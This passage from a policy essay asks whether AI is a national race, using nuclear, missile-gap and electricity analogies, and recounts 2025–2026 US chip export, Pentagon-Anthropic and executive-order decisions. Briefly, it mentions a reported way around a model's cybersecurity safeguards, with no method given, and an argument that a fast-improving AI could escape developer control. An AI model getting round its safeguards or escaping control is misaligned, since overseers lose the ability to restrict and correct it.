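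Leicht recommends that countries without frontier models make themselves equally hard to do without. They could keep control of scarce parts of the supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean high-bandwidth memory. They could also build data centres for American AI companies in return for access to any model on sale in the United States. He recommends making these deals with the companies rather than the US government, because the companies would then lobby against cutting off access in order to protect their investments. As in Putnam's two-level game, foreign governments would be recruiting allies inside American politics.

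His alternative is for a group of democracies to build their own frontier model, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. He thinks they could afford it but probably won't do it, because the project would have no clear way to earn the money back and would need American chips.

Open weights offer cheaper protection, because nobody can recall a model that a country has already downloaded. The country still needs enough chips to run it, and newer models if it wants to keep up. Open models tend to catch up within months, which Späth calls the great equaliser "for now". How long this lasts will depend on whether the leading companies can stop others from copying their models.

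## What earlier technologies show

Earlier technologies offer some evidence about how long a lead lasts and who profits once rivals have caught up. People who want a national project to build AGI usually compare AI to the atomic bomb, while sceptics prefer to compare it to electricity. The two comparisons suggest opposite answers about whether a state has to act as a single agent and whether the first country to develop a technology keeps the gains.

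### Four years with the only bomb

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US government came about as close to acting as a single agent as a large democracy ever has. One army general, Leslie Groves, controlled the money, the sites and the secrecy. The chemical company DuPont was reluctant to take part, but it built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

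Even the Manhattan Project was less national than it looks. Ferguson (2026), in the Hoover Institution paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that a Hungarian physicist, Leó Szilárd, saw that it might lead to a bomb. British scientists worked on the project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep collaborating after the war. In 1946 Congress, unaware of the agreement, passed a law that ended the sharing. This resembles what Putnam called involuntary defection. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

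The American atomic monopoly lasted from August 1945 to August 1949. It never became a decisive strategic advantage, partly because the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counted 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

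The US government was also unwilling to use the bombs it had. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air. Some prominent people wanted a harder line. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Ferguson finds American self-restraint in this period striking.

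Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was catching up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed it design details, and its first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. But even without spies, Soviet engineers would have known that a bomb was possible from the news that the United States had dropped two on Japan.

The American nuclear monopoly ended because of copying, but it had failed to produce dominance even while it lasted. The United States might have achieved much more if it had had hundreds of bombs in 1946 and a leader willing to use them. The case is therefore weaker evidence against a decisive advantage from AI than it first appears.

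The peaceful benefits of fission did not stay with the first country either. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors that its engineers originally based on an American design, while the United States gets less than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power. Ferguson draws a gloomier lesson, that a technology can spread widely as a weapon but poorly as a source of wealth. There are about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5% in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022.

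AI may be different. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design a better bomb, so the United States improved its bombs fairly slowly while the Soviet Union caught up. The owner of an AI that did AI research could pull further ahead while rivals copied the previous version. It could also run as many copies as the available chips allowed, whereas the United States spent three years with a dozen bombs. On the other hand, a spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product, while the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after receiving Fuchs's reports.

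Ferguson thinks a period like 1945 to 1949 may have begun with Mythos, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model in six to 18 months. In *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had already questioned whether hacking ability could work like a nuclear monopoly. His example was Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Writing the software was a small part of the cost. The attackers also had to build replicas of the Iranian site and get the program into computers that were not connected to the internet. Mythos makes finding flaws much cheaper, but attackers would still need a way to get their program into isolated machines.

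### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, two months later. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of this supposed "missile gap", attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy and deception, poor American intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests.

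American agencies disagreed about how large the gap would be. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the forecasts they had made the year before:

| Forecaster | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

Allison's governmental politics model would predict this order. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so it stood to receive most of the money if the Soviet threat was large. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Air Force's intelligence chief had predicted in November 1959 that the Soviets would have 800 ICBMs by mid-1963, 640 of them on launchers. But self-interest can't explain everything, because the CIA had no missiles to pay for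 and was also badly wrong.

Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. The National Security Archive dates the first Corona photographic satellites to August 1960, and Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, examined their pictures himself in January 1961. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the photographs showed no Soviet launchers, which were large and should have been easy to spot. Even so, another record from that year, published by the State Department, shows that the agencies' estimates for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" to 125. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint estimate from September, put the number at 10 to 25. Historians usually give the true figure as about four, which means the United States was ahead.

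Several people and organisations gained from the error. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and kept using it after the CIA director briefed him in July on the conflicting estimates, according to Military Wiki. Bird and Bird note that Washington began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and introduced new support for science and students. Khrushchev gained a reputation for strength without paying for the missiles to justify it. The United States did not reverse its spending after the error was corrected, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

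In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a CIA official wrote that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is probably fair, because forecasts ranged from 50 to 200 and politicians could pick the one that suited them.

The Soviet Union also gained little from being first to build an intercontinental ballistic missile. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and within four years the United States was well ahead.

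Ding warns against applying the missile comparison to AI, because AI will be part of many military and economic systems rather than a set of separate weapons that governments can count and stockpile. He is right, but this difference makes the mistake of 1960 easier to repeat. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside can do. Some of the organisations best placed to judge how close China is, such as American AI companies, also want policies that depend on the answer.

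### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that industrial revolutions made some countries more powerful than others because those countries used general-purpose technologies more widely. Such technologies keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, as Britain did in cotton textiles. Ding thinks this gives too much credit to inventors.

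A general-purpose technology does little for national productivity until many industries have reorganised their work around it, which usually takes decades. It then gives the countries that use it most widely slightly faster growth for a long time. For example, if two countries start with equal productivity and it grows by 2% a year in one and 1.5% in the other, the first will be about 22% more productive after 40 years.

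Ding traces the difference in speed mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, professional bodies and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. To replace a water wheel, a factory owner needs only a competent engineer who can fit a standard machine to his building and repair it when it breaks.

Ding (2024) summarises evidence from the first two industrial revolutions in *The Innovation Fallacy*. In the first, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain's rivals were better at training elite scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught applied mechanics to ordinary workers, and iron machinery spread through much of its economy. In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, though it did not make the most sophisticated machines. Technical colleges and standard sizes for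 screws and other parts helped the tools spread. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. According to a New Yorker article quoted by Princeton University Press, Ding also found that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and other new industries, so Japan should have overtaken the United States if leading sectors determined which country got ahead. Instead, computers spread faster through American offices, shops and banks, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding also runs a statistical test of the link between software engineering education and the spread of computers in a larger group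 of countries.

No government in these cases had to run the economy as one project. The British institutes were local associations that held evening lectures. The US federal government gave states land to fund colleges, but the states ran the colleges, and nobody was carrying out a plan to overtake Britain. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may even be better at training engineers, because they respond faster to what employers need.

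His theory therefore rejects two parts of the race view, that a state must act as one agent and that the first inventor wins. It supports a version of the third, since gains differed between countries because their education, standards and laws differed. This fits a view of states as jurisdictions better than one of states as contestants, although it implies that jurisdictions matter a lot. Britain, which fell behind the United States, was still richer in 1914 than in 1870.

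### Objections to Ding

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable on Ding's book, with his reply. Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted its use for policy. He argued that machine tools are easy to recognize as a general-purpose technology in hindsight, but that the next such technology is much harder to identify in advance. Even if officials could identify it, the benefits would arrive decades later, after they had left office. Ding answered that researchers can search patents to measure how many fields of invention a new technology appears in, and that governments can at least use a theory to work out what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

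Drezner also complained that the book leaves out politics, since training engineers and spreading a technology create losers who may resist. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen objected that the theory explains nothing if the evidence that a country had good institutions is that the technology spread there. They wanted Ding to specify which arrangements work before looking at the results. Ding conceded that he had not done so, and that the form of these arrangements had changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. This is the most serious gap in the theory, because a government that fully accepted it would still have to guess which institutions AI requires.

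David Kang's simpler explanation is that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%, compared with about 65% for China's total today. But Ding also says that Japan had only about half as many people as the United States. At 85% of American output per person, its total would have been about 43% of the American level, so the strong yen of the time must have raised the 71% figure a lot. Diffusion may explain why American productivity recovered, but Kang is right that Japan would have struggled to become the larger economy in any case.

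People who accept the theory also disagree about what it implies for AI. In 2024 Ding expected the United States to do better than China. He counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, against 29 Chinese ones, and pointed to China's slow adoption of cloud computing. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees that deployment decides the contest but argues that China may already be years ahead, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen similarly describe China's strategy as "diffusion-forward", according to the HBS AI Institute. A country can lead in one industry and lag in the rest, so China's use of AI in ports doesn't refute Ding, but it does cast doubt on his indicators, which were mostly about universities and earlier kinds of software.

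Some policy researchers still describe AI as a race, but a longer one. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI, which national security officials expect to end within a few years, with an "AI diffusion marathon", and proposes a national strategy for the marathon. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), also for RAND, would count each country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopted AI more slowly could then do better overall if it avoided disasters.

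The word "marathon" is still misleading, because a marathon has only one winner. A hospital in Ohio that uses AI well does not stop a hospital in Chengdu from doing the same. If diffusion is what matters, governments have a reason to improve their schools and public services whether or not they have a rival.

### Nobody won electricity

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions whether talk of winning makes sense for most inventions. He asks who won the electricity race. Thomas Edison became rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz, Henry Ford and later Toyota made fortunes from cars. British and American inventors contributed a great deal to computers, yet chip manufacturing is centred in Taiwan.

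Alexander accepts that countries race for some weapons. Nuclear weapons were unusual because a country either had them or didn't, and there was no slightly worse version that destroyed half a city. The stealth bomber is more typical. America's enemies had planes that were somewhat easier to detect, which put them at a disadvantage but not a hopeless one. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind still has models, though worse ones.

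His exception is a very fast takeoff, in which AI crosses a threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes impossible to close. That would be a race someone could win. But he thinks developers would have no chance to correct such a system between versions, so it would probably escape their control. He criticizes people as inconsistent when they dismiss safety concerns by calling AI an ordinary technology, then refuse to slow down because they say coming second would be a catastrophe.

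The argument works well against those people, but it doesn't address someone who expects neither an overnight takeoff nor a repeat of electricity. If AI research sped up tenfold over a year or two, a leader might gain a large military advantage while still having some time to test its systems. Many advocates of American leadership have this case in mind, and Alexander's two categories leave it out.

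He also generalizes too quickly from inventors to countries when he writes that electricity and cars left the balance of power unchanged. During those decades the United States became the world's leading industrial economy, a change that someone who looked only at Edison's heirs would miss. Ding would agree that the country didn't do so by inventing everything first.

The claim that all developed countries have electricity also leaves out developing countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay fell from over a century for steam and motor ships to about fifteen years for personal computers. Differences in when countries adopted technologies accounted for at least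 a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

A technology can arrive in a country without being widely used there. A country with one power station serving the capital has adopted electricity, even if most of its villages are dark. Comin and Martí Mestieri later measured how intensively countries used technologies once they had them. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. They attributed about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two changes.

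A technology can therefore reach nearly every country and still make the world more unequal, even if no inventor keeps it secret. Anyone with an internet connection can open an AI chatbot within days of its release, which would count as an extremely short adoption lag. But the historical record gives no reason to assume that all countries will use chatbots equally intensively.

### Two races at once

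The historian Ferguson sees two AI races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. He compares the first to *The Godfather*, in which five Mafia families fight over the new and lucrative narcotics trade while the authorities are too weak to restrain them. He compares the second to the nuclear arms race that led to the Cuban missile crisis.

Separating firms from states is better than saying that "America" is racing, and Ferguson gives plenty of evidence that the American side is divided. In May 2026, for instance, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to press reports. Meanwhile, Republican voters and state legislators were pressing for more regulation. Trump signed a weaker version of the order in June.

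Ferguson gives a bureaucratic account of the United States but applies a rational actor model to China. He reasons from what Xi Jinping might fear and from what the paper calls the paranoid psychology of Marxist-Leninist leaders. He suggests that Beijing, afraid of an American cyberattack, may try to gain control of TSMC before it is too late, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. This might happen, but the argument for it depends on modelling the two governments differently. A historian with only American speeches about "global AI dominance" to go on could make Washington look just as single-minded.

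Ferguson recommends an arms control agreement between the two governments and a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more capable models to the public. He expects that if the superpowers compete less, the companies will have less need to behave like Mafia families. Gan's model of three competing laboratories suggests otherwise, because commercial rivalry alone kept the laboratories racing.

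The history he cites also counts against his hope for early talks. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable when it chose to build weapons, and he observes that it would not discuss limits on them until it had caught up. Yet he argues that China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. A Chinese leader might calculate differently, especially one who expected the gap to grow, but the Soviet precedent is no reason to expect this.

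### What analogy cannot establish

Historical comparisons can refute a claim that something always happens. Nuclear weapons show that a monopoly on a terrible weapon need not lead to domination, and Japan shows that a country can lead in new industries without becoming the leading power. Such comparisons are much less useful for estimating what will happen with AI, because the choice of comparison depends on the point in dispute. Root starts his analysis of AGI with nuclear weapons, while RAND's earlier paper starts with diffusion. Deciding which is the better guide requires already knowing whether AI has a threshold beyond which followers can't recover.

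The number of cases is also small. The only nuclear monopoly belonged to a government with few bombs and a president who did not want another war. If that government had had more bombs or a different president, historians might now cite the monopoly as proof that being first is decisive. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample too, especially when researchers know who came out ahead before they start looking for the reason.

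A harder objection to Ding's argument is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could help people adopt it. A dynamo could not redesign a factory to run on electricity. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, Ding grants that AI might spread faster than its predecessors if it begins to improve itself. He still expects long delays, and cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. They also had to redefine their jobs around supervising it, and an army or a national economy would have far more to reorganise.

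A reader of the newsletter replied that Ding was not taking the possibility of rapid AI self-improvement seriously. That criticism is stronger now that Amodei has reported, in September 2026, that AI was speeding up its own development across the industry. Ding could still be right about the pace of adoption even if he is wrong about the pace of research, because faster research need not bring faster adoption. But his example is about the limits of particular AI systems, and a later system might do Friday's cleaning itself.

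Evidence about AI would be more informative than another analogy. Electricity would be a poor comparison if each new generation of models left the leading developer further ahead of its nearest rival, and armies and firms could use those models within weeks. If rivals instead kept catching up within months while users took years to adapt, there would be little reason to keep the nuclear comparison.

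## How the United States government has acted

Since 2022, American officials have made at least seven decisions about which AI chips China may buy, and some reversed earlier ones within months. A government can change its policy without changing its goal, so counting the reversals is less useful than asking who wanted each decision, who made it, and whether one goal could explain them all.

### Chips for China

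A year after the first export controls of October 2022, the Biden administration tightened them to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limit. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limit. One goal, limiting the computing power of developers in China, explains everything the government did up to this point.

The pattern changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted chip exports to China in April, then assured Nvidia in July that it could ship the H20 again. In late 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese buyers buy the H200, a more powerful chip.

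| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits, to catch chips designed around the rules | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and a similar AMD chip | Looser |
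| May 2026 | Confirmation that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in some third countries and for contract manufacturing | Tighter |

Under the January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can approve sales case by case, and the US government takes 25% of the revenue. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and got permission for nearly 880,000.

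People in and around the government disagree about whether such sales are wise. Nvidia and AMD argue that selling to China helps American security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied intensely for the H200 decision, and in October 2026 he was still advising Trump on AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The Republican chairs of the House committees on foreign affairs and on China want stricter controls, as do many Democrats. Anthropic has also argued for them.

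The licensing figures are public only because of this disagreement. Export licences are normally confidential, but in November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in export law to publish the figures, although the administration was from his own party. His committee also asked the head of the export office to testify.

The records include 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had put on its list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got licences for another 122,000. The Pentagon added those three to its list in February 2026, soon withdrew the list, and named them again in June, after Commerce had approved the sales. The list doesn't itself forbid exports, so Commerce broke no rule, but it was licensing chips for companies that the Pentagon was warning Americans about. In Korea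 JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, a former White House official doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

A defender of the policy could say that the permissions and bans are part of a single plan to sell China older chips, so that Chinese developers keep depending on American hardware, while withholding the newest. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current line. The approvals also show some restraint, since Alibaba got only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted.

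The timing fits lobbying better than strategy, however. If the controls were meant to keep China behind, officials should have tightened them as Chinese models improved. Instead, they loosened them in January 2026, when the best American and Chinese models were nearly level. The US government's 25% share of revenue is also hard to explain on security grounds, because it doesn't make the chips any less useful to Chinese developers.

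US officials disagreed about what their own export rules had been. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an enforcement gap that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months. When the export office confirmed in May that these sales required a licence, members of the administration disputed whether the gap had existed.

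In November a scandal at Nvidia helped push policy back towards restriction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Huang resigned on November 12 over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Four days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule also covers foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

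On the day Trump's Commerce Department announced the rule tightening the controls, he told reporters that selling China the less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing". A week later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the best-known opponent of the controls, after Trump had lobbied the board directly.

The government still licenses chip sales to China case by case, though this now matters less. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. It has since stopped shipping the chip there, even to buyers with American approval. Members of both parties in Congress are trying to write stricter controls into the annual defence bill.

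### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether a government can direct its own AI developers, which a ban on selling chips does not. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted contracts allowing it to use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and refused the terms.

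In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of military contracts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates the formal decision to March 3. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

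The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law behind that designation covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and Anthropic was not an adversary. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

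The judges also disagreed about the government's motive, though they had the same record in front of them. The judge in California found that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The majority in Washington found that they were responding to its refusal of a contract term. An analyst in Beijing will therefore struggle to infer the motive from the outcome.

Trump and the Pentagon's leaders did act together in this dispute, and they kept up the pressure for months. But their decision worked against another of the administration's aims. On June 5 Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security that directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some of those models were Anthropic's, which the Pentagon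 was removing at the time.

### The executive order of June 2

Meanwhile, officials were preparing rules for every company's frontier models. Their interest had grown after Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly an AI system could find software flaws. By May they had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before others got them, so that it could check the models for dangers.

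Trump was to sign the order on May 21, with technology executives beside him. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning without telling the officials in charge. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before he postponed the order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

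A rival group around the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted Trump to sign. So did part of his political base. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory.

Two weeks later Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The main change was a cut in the early access period from 90 days to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* attributes the delay to industry complaints about overregulation.

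Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of power grids or banks. Many reports described the 30 days as a review before public release but, as Just Security points out, those partners could then have the model to themselves indefinitely before the public sees it.

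The order also spreads responsibility across several agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the access scheme together, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count. An industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in the subject, and Frazier and Rozenshtein suspect that its role reflects Bessent's personal influence. This arrangement fits Allison's model of governmental politics.

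The president changed his mind after hearing from people outside the drafting process, then accepted most of the draft anyway. No new information about models or about China seems to have prompted the change. This makes it harder to explain the episode as the choice of a unitary government that wanted security without losing speed, weighed the costs of a long review, and settled on a shorter one, though such an account is possible. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that American AI policy depends on whom Trump last spoke to. That may be unfair to a president who did sign in the end, but it describes the May decision accurately.

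### Two models go offline

One section of the order states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. The section left the government's existing legal powers unchanged, although many people took it as a promise that companies could release what they liked. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this was the only way to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable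 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around some of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks. The company replied that the weakness was narrow, that other companies' models could already do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials could not easily make their case in public without drawing attention to the weakness.

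Outsiders couldn't tell what the order was for. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote on X that it might be a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme national-security hawkishness. He also pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using the best American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the ban would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, which would help China, the ban's presumed target.

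On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the ban. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the ban if the company did not keep these promises.

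The ban and the executive order were probably not planned as one strategy, though in hindsight they can look like an offer of voluntary cooperation backed by a threat. OpenAI gave that reading some support when it limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. But US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so the government could have objected before hundreds of millions of people could use the model. The executive order gave the NSA and the Treasury the leading roles, whereas the letter came from Commerce, which the order had mentioned only as a department to consult. It also took 18 days to reach terms that officials could have asked for at the start.

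Csaszar and Eklund's work on companies suggests another explanation, that the government acted drastically because one department could go ahead without the others' consent. In June, doing so took only a single letter. European politicians who called the ban a "kill switch" and demanded their own AI industry were reacting to what the United States could do, whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Security agencies take the lead

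In the second half of 2026, security agencies had a growing role in AI policy. The Next Web reported in September that three of them had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to a notice cited by the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times.

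These measures all serve to keep Chinese developers at a distance, but they restrict government offices much more than companies. Microsoft still offers a DeepSeek model to its customers, and in October Amazon added a model from the Chinese firm Zhipu to its cloud service. The measures also did not prevent diplomacy. Around the same time, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks. Rivals often talk while they compete, but an observer who knew only about the DeepSeek ban would not have expected this dialogue.

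On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He had just ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic.

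This could be the start of a more unified policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, so he has more authority to settle disputes than an informal adviser would. But Sacks and Huang kept their access to the president, and Clayton can't coordinate decisions made by telephone without him. The group's report is not due until early 2027, after the other decisions described here.

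The NSA was already doing more than the executive order suggested. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies told the government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked them and Google to pause this research, partly for fear that China might steal the results. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the government has something close to the licensing system Sacks warned about, but it is secret and has no published rules.

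Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that all three had, and that Anthropic had held off since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement of December 5. They defended this kind of testing as best practice, because people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it, and supported the government's call to adopt newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. They also wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for such work and first access to important results.

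In December, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was consulting Anthropic about some of the most sensitive discoveries in computing while Pentagon lawyers were defending the department's right to exclude the company as a security risk. Each position may be sensible by itself. An agency that breaks codes needs to know what Anthropic has found, and a commander may reasonably want software whose maker can't veto its use. But an official responsible for all relations with Anthropic would find it awkward to hold both positions.

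### Washington and the states

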